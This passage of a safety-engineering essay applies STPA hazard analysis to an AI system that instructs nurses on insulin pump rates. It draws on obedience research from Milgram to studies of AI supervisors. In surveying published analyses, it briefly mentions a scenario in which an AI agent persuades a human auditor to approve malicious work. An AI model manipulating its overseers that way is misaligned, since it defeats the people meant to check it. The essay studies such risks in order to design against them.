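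Phillips and colleagues doubt that "algorithm" is the right word for what people do. They favour the view that people pursue goals by trial and error and adjust as they go. For example, a truck driver may head for a closed terminal just to see whether it is closed. They add that France accepted that no internal algorithm can explain human decisions, which also depend on things like emotion and fatigue. This is a good reason to treat a written X as a guess about people's habits rather than a specification, and to check it by watching them work.

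### Where a bad instruction comes in

An unsafe instruction passes through the nurse unchanged in the actuator model, but the controller model treats it as one of the nurse's inputs. Leveson and Thomas call this cause of a UCA an "unsafe control input". The AI system's UCA (instructing 4 units for a patient who is no longer being fed) is then part of the loss scenario for the nurse's UCA (setting the pump to 4).

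The AI system's instruction can't be the whole scenario, because the analyst still has to explain why the nurse acted on it. The simplest explanation is that X did not apply, so the nurse carried out the instruction. But the instruction may also have changed what the nurse believed. A nurse who sees a high rate may take it as evidence that the patient's glucose is high, and then see no reason to object. In that case, a new glucose reading might help, but checking the screen again won't.

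Stringfellow adds the case of incomplete input. Someone told to control the level of a chemical in a tank can pursue that goal competently and still cause an accident if nobody has told them how full the tank can safely be. Similarly, an instruction to give 4 units would be safer if it added "while the feed is running".

### Following an instruction takes decisions

Even a nurse who never refuses an instruction has decisions to make. The classic study of this is Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, filmed people who were new to a photocopier with a computerized help system. They worked in pairs so that their conversation would reveal their reasoning. The system worked out a plan from the job they described and displayed the instructions step by step.

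The machine could detect only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or closing a cover. It could not detect the users' conversation or their puzzled looks. Sometimes users did the wrong thing in a way the machine registered as correct, so the next instruction appeared and they carried on without realizing anything was wrong. When an instruction appeared a second time, they had to work out whether to do the step again or whether the first attempt had failed.

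Suchman argued that no instruction can be complete. The reader always has to connect the words with the objects in front of them and judge whether an action has worked. A nurse told to "set the pump to 1.5 units per hour" may have to work out which of the patient's three pumps is meant, and must decide whether to do it now or after finishing another task. If the same instruction appears again ten minutes later, the nurse has to guess whether the AI system failed to register the change or is just repeating itself.

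This is a strong argument against modeling a person as a passive actuator, but it is weaker evidence that people act as a safeguard. Suchman's users were deciding how to follow the instructions, and a person can do that carefully without asking whether to follow them. A nurse who finds the right pump, waits for the right moment and enters exactly 4 units has made several good decisions, but the patient is still in danger because the instruction itself was unsafe.

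### Control that exists only in the diagram

The main objection to the controller model is that the analyst may credit people with control they can't exercise. A nurse may have six patients, no way to see what the AI system assumed, and a manager who asks about every declined instruction. Drawing this nurse as a controller makes it look as though someone is checking the AI system's work.

Stringfellow writes that the idea of a second person stepping in when the first one fails "is often fantasy", though organizations often duplicate people the way safety engineers duplicate parts. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, two crew members were responsible for making sure that the bow doors were closed, but the same circumstances kept both away. A hospital that counts on a busy nurse to catch the AI system's mistakes makes a similar assumption.

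Defenders of STPA can reply that the method exists to expose this gap. The analyst turns the nurse's UCA into a constraint: the nurse must not set a fed patient's rate when the feed has stopped. The analyst then asks what could prevent the nurse from meeting it. The nurse may lack feedback, because the screen doesn't show that the AI system assumed the patient was being fed. The nurse may also lack authority, or may lack time, because the instruction expires in two minutes and checking takes five.

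Harrington includes prompts for cases where the person lacks authority. In one, the person's job was to act on the information without questioning it. In another, the person had to carry out the unsafe action whatever the information showed. Harrington also gives the example of a hospital manager who can see that there are too few nurses but has no power to hire more, so better information would not help.

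Each gap has a different remedy. The engineers can display the assumption about feeding. They can also allow more time or have the pump keep a safe rate until the nurse has checked. The hospital can give nurses a written right to refuse. If none of this is practical, the nurse can't meet the constraint and the engineers have to enforce it elsewhere, for example with a limit in the pump.

The reply is good, but only if the analyst finishes the work. An analyst who stops after the third step has a list of things the nurse must not do, but no account of whether the nurse can avoid doing them. A hospital could copy that list into a training manual and believe it had added a safeguard. To guard against this, the analyst can record the feedback, time and authority a person would need to meet each constraint, and who will provide them, next to the constraint itself.

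## One insulin-pump loop analysed both ways

An analyst can compare the two models by applying both to the same loop with the same hazards. Suppose the hospital defines the safe range for blood glucose as 4 to 10 millimoles per litre. (These limits are only illustrative, and a real unit would get them from its clinicians.) The two hazards are then glucose below 4 and glucose above 10, which the tables below mark as "low" and "high". A command counts as unsafe if it causes either state or keeps the patient in it.

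The pump runs at its current rate until someone changes it. The AI system's instruction stays on the screen until the AI system withdraws or replaces it.

### The AI system's unsafe control actions

The AI system has one control action, the instruction "set the rate to *r*".

| Type | The AI system's UCA |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Gives no instruction to lower the rate when glucose is falling towards 4 [low] |
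| Not provided | Gives no instruction to raise the rate when glucose is above 10 and not coming down [high] |
| Provided | Instructs a rate above zero when glucose is already below 4 [low] |
| Provided | Instructs a fed patient's rate when the feed has stopped [low] |
| Provided | Instructs too low a rate when glucose is above 10 [high] |
| Too early | Instructs a higher rate before a stopped feed has restarted [low] |
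| Too late | Instructs a lower rate only after glucose has fallen below 4 [low] |
| Applied too long | Leaves an instruction on the screen after glucose has fallen too far for that rate [low] |

The third row, for example, gives the constraint that the AI system must not instruct a rate above zero when glucose is below 4.

The last row is easy to miss because the fourth type applies only to commands that have a duration. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses an AI coding agent, leaves the column for this type blank for all seven commands. An insulin instruction has a duration, although it also looks like a momentary message. A nurse may read it twenty minutes after it appears, so it matters how long it stays displayed.

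This table is the same in both models. The AI system is the source of every entry, and the contexts describe only the patient, the feed and the screen.

### The nurse as an actuator

With the nurse on the control path, the list of UCAs is already complete and the analyst can move on to loss scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* uses a method of Thomas's that sorts these scenarios by four questions:

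1. Why would the controller give an unsafe command even though its feedback is correct?
2. Why would it give one because its feedback is wrong, late or missing?
3. Why might nobody carry out a correct command, or carry it out badly?
4. Why might the process not respond to a correct command that reaches it?

A nurse who carries out instructions comes up only under the third question. (Staff who chart the feed come up under the second, because they supply feedback.) Suppose a colleague has stopped the feed and charted it, and the AI system correctly tells the nurse to lower the rate from 4 units per hour to 1. With invented time limits, the analyst might write:

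| What happens to the instruction | Design requirement |
|---|---|
| The nurse is with another patient and does not see it [low] | The system must alert a second nurse if nobody confirms a lower rate within five minutes |
| The nurse confirms it but forgets to change the pump [low] | The pump must report its rate to the AI system, which must repeat the instruction while the two differ |
| The nurse keys in 10 instead of 1.0 [low] | The pump must reject any rate other than the instructed one |
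| The nurse sets the pump to 1 after forty minutes [low] | The instruction must expire after ten minutes, and the AI system must calculate a new one from a fresh reading |
| The nurse changes the next patient's pump [low for this patient, high for the other] | The pump must accept a new rate only after the nurse has scanned the patient's wristband |

These requirements are useful and testable. They are all meant to make the pump's rate match the instruction sooner and more reliably. If that were the only goal, the engineers would connect the AI system directly to the pump, because a cable would transmit instructions with fewer errors than a nurse.

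### The nurse as a controller

The analyst now goes through the same four types for the nurse's control action, which is setting the pump's rate, and lists the feedback the nurse would need to meet each constraint.

| Type | The nurse's UCA | Constraint on the nurse | Feedback the nurse needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not lower the rate when glucose is falling towards 4 [low] | Lower the rate before glucose reaches 4 | The glucose trend, and an alarm that the nurse can hear away from the bedside |
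| Not provided | Does not raise the rate when glucose is above 10 and not coming down [high] | Raise the rate if glucose stays above 10 | The glucose trend and the pump's actual rate |
| Provided | Sets the instructed rate, which is above zero, when glucose is already below 4 [low] | Do not set any rate above zero when glucose is below 4 | A reading from the last few minutes, next to the instruction |
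| Provided | Sets the instructed rate, meant for a fed patient, when the feed has stopped [low] | Do not set a fed patient's rate when the feed has stopped | Whether the feed is running, and whether the AI system assumed that it was |
| Provided | Sets a different rate when the instructed one is right [low or high] | Do not depart from a rate that suits the patient | The instruction and the pump's rate side by side, with the reasons for the instruction |
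| Too late | Lowers the rate only after glucose has fallen below 4 [low] | Lower the rate within the time the patient's condition allows | When the instruction appeared, and how soon glucose will reach 4 |
| Applied too long | Leaves the pump stopped after glucose has risen above 10 [high] | Restart insulin once glucose has recovered | A reminder that the pump is off, and repeated readings |

Any rate above zero is unsafe when glucose is below 4, so the word "instructed" in the third row is not strictly necessary, and the constraint omits it. It is still worth keeping in the UCA because it reminds readers that a nurse can do exactly as told and still act unsafely.

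The nurse can do this even if the AI system chose the rate correctly. Suppose glucose is 7 at two o'clock and the AI system displays an instruction to set 3 units per hour, the correct rate at the time. The nurse arrives at half past two, when glucose has dropped to 3.8, and sets the pump to 3. The AI system's UCA was to leave the instruction on the screen.

Thomas's questions produce a very different set of scenarios when the nurse is the controller. For the third row of the table, they might be:

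1. The nurse sees a reading of 3.6 but sets the instructed rate anyway, assuming that the AI system has already taken the reading into account.
2. The latest reading on the screen is an hour old, and the nurse thinks that glucose is still 7.
3. The nurse decides to stop the insulin, but the pump rejects any rate other than the instructed one.
4. The nurse stops the pump, but glucose keeps falling because of the insulin already in the patient's body.

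The nurse chose correctly in the last two, so strictly speaking they explain how the patient can still come to harm, rather than why the nurse set an unsafe rate.

### Where the two analyses differ

Here "safe" describes an instruction that suits the patient's actual condition.

| What happens | Actuator model | Controller model |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse carries out a safe instruction | Nothing to record | Nothing to record |
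| The nurse does not carry out a safe instruction | A loss scenario on the AI system's control path | The same loss scenario, and a UCA of the nurse |
| The nurse carries out an unsafe instruction | A UCA of the AI system | A UCA of the AI system and a UCA of the nurse |
| The nurse does not carry out an unsafe instruction | A UCA of the AI system | A UCA of the AI system |

Both models record a nurse who fails to follow a good instruction. Only the controller model records a nurse who follows a bad one.

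The nurse in the previous section declined 20 safe instructions and 6 of the 10 unsafe ones. With the actuator model, an analyst can look for ways to reduce the refusals of safe instructions, but can address the four unsafe instructions that the nurse carried out only by improving the AI system. With the controller model, the analyst also asks why the nurse carried out those four, and treats the six refusals of unsafe instructions as something the hospital would want to preserve.

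But declining an unsafe instruction may not be enough. Suppose the pump is running at 3 units per hour when the feed stops, and the AI system tells the nurse to set it to 4. A nurse who declines avoids one UCA, but 3 may also be too much for an unfed patient. If the nurse doesn't lower the rate, the first row of the nurse's table applies. The actuator model doesn't include the duty to lower the rate without being told, because an actuator acts only on commands.

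The models can also lead to contradictory designs. In the actuator analysis, the pump must reject any rate other than the instructed one. This prevents a nurse from setting 10 instead of 1.0, but also from setting zero when glucose is 3.6. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident with a similar cause. An airliner's software was meant to stop pilots from activating the thrust reversers in the air by mistake. On a very wet runway, the wheels hydroplaned and the software didn't register the landing, so the pilots could not activate the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

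A better requirement would have the pump let the nurse lower or stop the insulin at any time, and ask for a second confirmation only when the nurse sets a rate above the instructed one. Too little insulin is also a hazard, so the AI system would still have to point out any difference from the instructed rate.

### Does the nurse's list shorten the AI system's?

After listing the nurse's UCAs, an analyst may be tempted to remove some of the AI system's. An unsafe instruction can't hurt the patient until the nurse acts on it, and the nurse now has a constraint against doing so, so the instruction may no longer seem hazardous.

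This misuses a worst-case method, since the worst case here is just a nurse following the instructions on the screen, as the unit expects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also leaves out mitigations at this step.

Removing an entry also removes the constraint that comes from it. If the analyst deletes "instructs a rate above zero when glucose is already below 4", no engineer has to make the AI system check for this. The check would be simple, because the AI system already receives the readings. Without it, the nurse has to catch the problem every time. (Both lists assign safety requirements. Neither settles who is to blame after an accident.)

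Something close to this happened in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), which analyses Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. In the paper's explanation of the method, someone loses benefits because a person fails to overturn a wrong recommendation. The paper classes the tool's error as "a worst-case environmental condition", and the printed excerpt of the analysis contains no UCAs for Avola.

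In STPA, the environment is whatever the system's stakeholders do not control. The city commissioned Avola and manages its maintenance, so the tool's errors seem to belong inside the system. De Troya and colleagues include two UCAs about correcting the tool, one where nobody requests a change and one where the designer fails to correct the model, but both deal with errors after they have occurred. A UCA for Avola itself, such as "recommends denial when the applicant is eligible", would give the designers a requirement they could test before anyone used the tool.

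An analyst may regard a recommendation as information rather than a command, in which case it isn't a control action and can't be an unsafe control action (UCA). This reasoning doesn't apply to the insulin system, because its instructions are commands.

### Does it matter how the analyst draws the nurse?

Leveson and Thomas say that labelling mistakes usually matter little, and this is true of the mistake they had in mind, labelling a command as feedback. If the analyst models the nurse as a controller, that mistake removes the AI system's table of unsafe control actions, but the analyst will still find the bad instruction under the second of Thomas's questions.

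The reassurance fails if the analyst draws the nurse as an actuator. In the uncharted feed example, the nurse sets the pump to 4 as instructed. The first two questions are about why the AI system gave that instruction, and the answer is that nobody had charted the change. The third and fourth do not apply because they assume a correct command. None of the four covers why the nurse carried out the instruction, so an analyst can answer them all correctly without considering it.

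While looking for missing feedback, the analyst may still find part of the problem, which is that the nurse could have told the AI system about the feed. This might lead to a "feed stopped" button on the screen, which would be an improvement. But the button would help only if the nurse remembered to press it, and the analysis would still not cover a nurse who forgot and then set the pump to 4.

Even an analyst who knows the control path has a second controller can miss this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* has a category of loss scenario for commands that another controller must relay. The risks it lists are delay and non-compliance, and a controller who promptly relays a harmful command presents neither.

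The paper is more cautious than the Handbook about the analyst's choices. It treats what counts as a controller as a matter of judgement and accepts that different analysts would plausibly identify different sets of hazards. This caution seems right for the nurse. An analyst who draws a person as an actuator should record the reason so that a reviewer can challenge it.

### How published analyses of AI systems draw people

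Analysts who have applied STPA to AI systems represent people in several ways, sometimes within one diagram. In most of these analyses, people supervise an AI system instead of taking instructions from it. These analyses are therefore better precedents for recording a person's agreement with an AI system's mistake than for modeling a command like the nurse's.

Mylius treats one person's judgement as feedback. In an analysis of an AI agent working inside the company that develops it, software sends suspicious work to a human auditor to check. If the auditor wrongly approves it, Mylius records a UCA for the software, in which its request "receives feedback that a malicious solution was trustworthy". The entry is odd because the mistake was the auditor's, and the software was right to request the check. Inverting the UCA produces a constraint that the software can't meet, because it can't make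 the auditor answer correctly.

Mylius's loss scenarios do cover the human side of the problem. In one, the agent has persuaded the auditor to approve the work, and the causes include the lack of a second check and the failure to rotate auditors. Leveson and Thomas's reassurance holds here because the auditor's verdict goes back to the software as feedback, and analysts using STPA ask why feedback might be wrong. The nurse's action goes down to the patient, however, so the method doesn't prompt an analyst who draws the nurse as an actuator to ask the same about that action.

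Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, write that people may be part of the controller, the controlled process, the sensing or the actuation. In their example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in online chats, and staff carry out changes to the agent's settings. In the scenario they develop for these staff, threats go undetected during a delay. They do not consider staff who promptly carry out a harmful change, an omission one would expect from the actuator model. They also exclude cases where an AI system is the controller, so their framework does not cover the nurse's situation.

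A diagram can show people as controllers without including approval of the AI system's work among their control actions. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches*, a software engineer can stop the AI coding agent, send it commands and change its permissions. The engineer has no control action for accepting the agent's code, although the paper's separate governance analysis includes people who approve or reject code changes. There are therefore UCAs for the agent writing harmful code and for the engineer failing to correct the agent, but none for anyone approving the code.

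An analysis may also treat the person who acts on an AI system's output mainly as someone to protect. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) analyses an app that recommends outdoor trails. One hazard is that the app recommends trails in dangerous conditions. The UCAs the paper works through are those of data scientists who change the app's language model or its prompts, while the app's users are among the stakeholders who could suffer a loss. An analyst who modelled the users as controllers would also have to consider a user setting off on a recommended trail in a storm.

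The analysis of Avola comes closest to the controller model of the nurse. One of its UCAs is "Caseworker approves erroneous Avola recommendation", which corresponds to the nurse setting an unsafe rate. But de Troya and colleagues are inconsistent about the type of UCA. When they explain the method, they describe a person's failure to overturn a wrong recommendation as an action "not provided when needed".

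The right type depends on what happens if the caseworker does nothing. If the recommendation takes effect automatically, the unsafe act is failing to overturn it. According to the city, Avola makes no decisions automatically and caseworkers have the final say, so "approves" is the better description. The remedies also differ. Designers need to prompt caseworkers to step in if the problem is a failure to overturn recommendations, but if caseworkers approve wrong ones, designers can make approval conditional, for example on a check that the applicant's data are up to date. The insulin system is like the approval case, because the pump stays at its old rate until the nurse changes it.

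De Troya and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers may have to give written reasons for disagreeing with Avola, while quality assurance staff check whether such disagreements are justified. If so, the city would learn when caseworkers wrongly overrule the tool but not when they wrongly agree with it. The city also has no error rate for Avola. Staff who assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Similarly, a hospital that reviews only declined instructions would also have to check a sample of the ones nurses followed to find out how often they carry out unsafe instructions.

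## Obedience: people who object and still comply

Under the controller model, the analyst must explain why a nurse would set an unsafe rate. Often the nurse won't know that the rate is unsafe. But a nurse may also know, say so, and set the pump anyway. Psychologists call this obedience. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* lists its usual elements: a legitimate authority, a demand that the person sees as immoral, a feeling of conflict, and a decision to comply. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which an authority told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger.

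### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran these experiments in 1961 and 1962. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) summarizes the version he published in 1963, in which 40 men aged 20 to 50 each played the "teacher" in what they took to be a study of learning. The experimenter and the "learner" both worked for Milgram. The teacher had to punish each wrong answer with a stronger shock, from 15 volts to 450. Nobody told the teacher that the shocks were fake. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used scripted prompts such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

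*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results of 23 versions of Milgram's experiment from his records. In the version it uses as a baseline, the learner sat in the next room and the teacher could hear him scream. Of the 40 teachers in that version, 25 went all the way to 450 volts. That rate was about 500 times what psychiatrists had predicted from the written plan.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts |
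|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch, and the participant only reads out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two other teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| The learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The learner mentions heart trouble at the start | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Nothing (baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
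| The experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves after telling the participant to continue | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

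Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, to estimate the effect of each change while controlling for the others. Explicit orders to increase the shocks had the largest effect, followed by peers who refused. The learner's heart trouble had no effect. Most of the changes appear in only one or two versions, each with 20 or 40 people, so the middle rows could easily have come out in a different order.

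The spread from 2.5% to 92.5% across Milgram's conditions is still far too wide to be chance, which is a problem for the actuator model. An engineer can measure how often a valve fails to respond and use that number elsewhere, but a carry-out rate measured in one condition would have been badly wrong for another.

In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner asked him to carry on. All 20 teachers stopped. If we treat this as a 100% carry-out rate for a safe instruction, compared with 62.5% for the unsafe ones in the baseline, the teachers' selectivity was 37.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough and probably overstates their selectivity, since many of them would have been glad to stop.

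### Burger's partial replication

No ethics committee today would approve Milgram's full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. In the version he copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) had gone on to the end. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Burger calls 150 volts "something of a 'point of no return.'"

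Burger tested 70 adults, and 70% were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's participants. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 33 men who went past 150 volts in Milgram's 1960s study, 79% continued to the end. Applying that rate to Burger's participants gives a full obedience rate of about 55%, but this assumes that they would have behaved like Milgram's.

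Burger's experimenters repeatedly reminded participants that they could stop at any time, and most carried on regardless, according to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*. Burger also had some participants watch one other person refuse, which did not significantly reduce compliance. Milgram had used two refusers, which may explain the difference. Either way, the 10% in the table is weaker evidence for the influence of dissenting peers than it looks.

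### Nurses who took orders by telephone

A 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues is much closer to the insulin example. A man telephoned nurses on duty, gave the name of a doctor they didn't know, and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of it in the cabinet, labeled with a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade nurses to act on such an order, but 21 of the 22 set out to give the dose.

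When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses, 31 said they would refuse, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A hospital that asks its staff whether they would carry out an unsafe instruction should therefore give little weight to their answers. In interviews afterwards, the nurses who had complied said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when nurses did not follow them.

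This study's results are less clear than Milgram's, though people often cite the two together. About half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high but assumed it was safe because a doctor had ordered it. The rest had not noticed. An analyst using STPA would record a wrong process model for both groups, because the first was wrong about the danger and the second about the dose. The nurses' readiness to break the rule about telephone orders needs a separate explanation, and the doctors' annoyance seems a good one.

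Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977, but used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 nurses complied, though this count comes from student revision cards (Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*), so it deserves some caution. According to Simply Psychology, the important difference was that the nurses knew what an overdose would do and could use this to justify a refusal. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, puts more emphasis on the chance to discuss the order.

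Rank and Jacobson changed both the nurses' familiarity with the drug and their chance to consult others, so we can't tell from their result which one mattered. The distinction is important for the insulin system because nurses know insulin at least as well as Valium, but a nurse alone at four in the morning may have nobody to ask.

### Instruments or followers

In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram settled on what he called the agentic state as his explanation for obedience. Someone in this state feels like an instrument of the authority, attends to its demands, and no longer feels responsible for the outcome. This is close to the actuator model, but it describes how people see themselves rather than what they can do.

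The version in which someone else pressed the switch fits this explanation well. A recent experiment in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) also fits it, but only weakly. Some participants only tested and punished the learner, while others taught him first, which ought to make it harder to feel like a mere instrument. Of the 40 who had not taught him, 36 went to 150 volts. Refusal rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who had taught the learner needed more prompting to continue.

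In a 2016 study, Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested whether following orders weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their actions and the effects. Participants pressed a key that gave another participant a painful shock or took some of their money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Participants judged the delay to be longer under orders than when they chose freely, which the researchers took as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. The measure is indirect, and a weaker sense of agency may be a result of obeying rather than a reason for it.

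Other evidence counts against the agentic state, in which a person attends only to the authority. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), 40 people went through a simulated version of the experiment. They tried to help the learner by stressing the correct word as they read out the options, and they did this more than a control group who read the same words outside the simulation.

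Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher have instead proposed engaged followership, the idea that people comply because they identify with the authority's cause, in this case science, and believe that the unpleasant task serves it. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged several versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 actors who stayed in character but did not know what would happen. The more an actor identified with the experimenter rather than the learner, the stronger the shocks they gave. The prompt that most resembled a bare order, which told the actors they had no other choice, was the least effective, and nearly all of them refused after hearing it.

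This theory also has mixed support. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told participants in an online task that they were helping either neuroscience or social science, expecting people to identify more with neuroscience, the "harder" science. The neuroscience group completed more trials in two studies, but a third study did not reproduce the effect. Grzyb and Dolinski object that people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the task as a commercial marketing test. They add that experts thought teachers in Milgram's fifth version would probably identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet obedience in that version was among the highest.

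Each theory probably describes some of the participants. Embarrassment may be a third influence. Milgram noted that people dreaded seeming rude if they stopped in front of the experimenter, and a teacher whose experimenter has left the room can stop without a face-to-face confrontation.

### Orders from robots and AI supervisors

A nurse might find it easier to refuse an AI system than a person, because the system has no social standing to lose. Experiments so far have had conflicting results.

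Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's procedure up to 150 volts, with a robot giving the commands to 20 people and a professor giving them to another 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. The other two people in each group withdrew at the seventh button or later. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Some of the robot's authority may also have come from the university that recruited the participants.

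In a study by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) that used a tedious task that harmed nobody, obedience was 63% for a humanoid robot and 75% for a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott tested unethical instructions from a supervisor in four online experiments with 1,701 participants. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to cut the salary of a single parent by up to $5,000. After each participant proposed a cut, a supervisor replied that single parents take more days off and that the cut should be $4,151. The supervisor was either a human called Alex Davie or an AI system called CompNet. The researchers measured how far the participant then moved:

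adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (instructed cut − first cut)

An adherence of 0 means the participant ignored the instruction, and 1 means they complied fully. The average was 0.31 for the human and 0.24 for the AI system. For someone who first proposed $1,000, these figures correspond to final cuts of about $1,977 and $1,756. The difference was similar in the fourth experiment (0.40 and 0.29), where participants believed they were reducing a real person's bonus.

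The researchers thought that people might obey an AI system less because they think it has less of a mind. The results only partly support this. Participants obeyed a human supervisor less when he was described as lacking empathy and foresight, and his average of 0.26 was about the same as the AI system's. But giving the AI system a human voice, a human name and supposed emotions did not raise adherence. A statistical model of the first experiment also suggested that the people who most readily obey their bosses showed an especially large drop when the boss was an AI system. A hospital therefore can't assume that the nurses who defer most to their bosses will also defer most to the software.

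These averages also show that compliance can be partial. A nurse who doubts an instruction to set 4 units per hour may set 3 instead, which can still be a UCA if the feed has stopped.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues studied how workers respond to an AI manager in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025). The AI manager gave lower ratings than human managers and cut wages by 40%, but the 382 workers did not lose motivation or find their treatment less fair. They reacted less emotionally to an AI system's judgement than to a person's. If nurses react the same way, they may feel less pressure from an AI system, but also less of the indignation that leads people to object.

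None of these participants had worked with the machine for long. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military decisions, notes that most research in this area studies single encounters in a laboratory. A nurse might receive dozens of instructions from an AI system in a shift, nearly all of them good, and could come to trust the system too much, which is a separate problem from complying despite an objection.

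The version of Milgram's experiment that used recorded instructions may be the best guide to how people respond to a message on a screen. It had Yale's authority but no experimenter in the room, and 37.5% of participants still continued to the highest shock level.

### Where the fault lies in the nurse's box

Many of Milgram's teachers protested and then pressed the switch. If we take their protests at face value, they believed they were causing harm, so the fault was in the control algorithm. In the insulin example, the nurse's rule is "do as instructed unless X". The same fault would mean either that X covers the situation but the nurse doesn't act on it, or that X includes a further condition such as "and nobody will mind".

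In the earlier calculation of when refusing is the better choice, the experimenter's presence raised *k*, what a person stands to lose by refusing. The teachers' estimate of *p*, the probability that the instruction was unsafe, could have been close to 1 and still below the threshold for refusing.

The agentic state and engaged followership both fit this reading, but they describe different faults. A person in the agentic state leaves the decision to someone else, while an engaged follower decides but gives too much weight to the authority's goal. A hospital would want to make the first kind of nurse feel responsible for the rate, and to remind the second that the goal is the patient's safety, not the new system's success.

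The rival explanation is that the process model was wrong. A teacher might have protested at the screams but still assumed that a Yale scientist would not let anyone come to serious harm. Half of Hofling's compliant nurses reasoned this way about the doctor. This explanation would also explain why so few teachers continued when two experimenters disagreed, since one expert had just told them that the other was wrong.

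Two of Milgram's comparisons make this an unlikely explanation for most of his results. The learner's cries were strong evidence of harm, but hearing them reduced the number of teachers who went to the end only from 26 to 25. When the experimenter left the room, the shocks stayed the same, but the number fell from 25 to 9. Some teachers may have needed the experimenter there to reassure them, but that seems unlikely to account for such a large drop.

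The participants' doubts about the set-up are a more serious problem. Haslam and colleagues note that many seem to have been sceptical, that some versions were hard to take seriously, and that the experimenter often departed from his script. Someone who thinks the shocks are fake and continues has a correct process model and a good control algorithm. The 62.5% figure therefore probably overstates the share of people who would knowingly injure someone.

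Such doubts explain the differences between versions less well, unless people were more sceptical in exactly the versions where more of them obeyed. Two other designs avoid this problem. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method in which participants take turns giving and receiving real shocks, so nobody has to believe a cover story. But these shocks are only mildly painful. Hofling's nurses believed the patient and the doctor were real, but about half of them had not noticed the overdose. No experiment here combines serious harm, full belief and full knowledge, so the control-algorithm reading is the best explanation of Milgram's pattern rather than an established fact about nurses.

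### Which design changes should help

The reading makes predictions about a nurse who already thinks that the instruction is wrong.

| Change to the insulin system | Closest evidence | Predicted effect on unsafe instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the danger of low glucose in more detail | Screams and heart trouble made almost no difference | Little |
| A written policy says that nurses may refuse | Burger's participants heard repeatedly that they could stop | Little by itself |
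| The nurse can lower or pause the insulin with one button, without justifying it to anyone first | Obedience fell when the experimenter left | Fewer carried out |
| The nurse can call a pharmacist who has the power to overrule the AI system | Obedience fell when experimenters disagreed, and when nurses could consult colleagues | Fewer carried out |
| The AI system gives a range and the nurse chooses the rate | Only 1 of 40 went to the end when choosing the shock level | Fewer carried out, but the nurse may choose badly |
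| The nurse presses "Approve" and the pump sets itself | 37 of 40 continued when someone else pressed the switch | More carried out |

The first prediction applies only to nurses who already know that the feed has stopped. Other nurses need that information, and Rank and Jacobson's result suggests that knowledge can also give people the confidence to refuse. Engineers should therefore still display the AI system's assumption about feeding, but they should not expect the display to help a nurse who can see the problem and is afraid of the phone call.

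The actuator analysis required the AI system to repeat an instruction for as long as the pump's rate differed from it, in case the nurse had forgotten. That requirement now looks risky, because a nurse who had deliberately left the pump alone would see the same instruction repeatedly, much as Milgram's hesitant teachers were told that the experiment required them to continue. The screen could instead show one prompt for the nurse to indicate whether they missed the instruction or declined it, and repeat the instruction only if they missed it.

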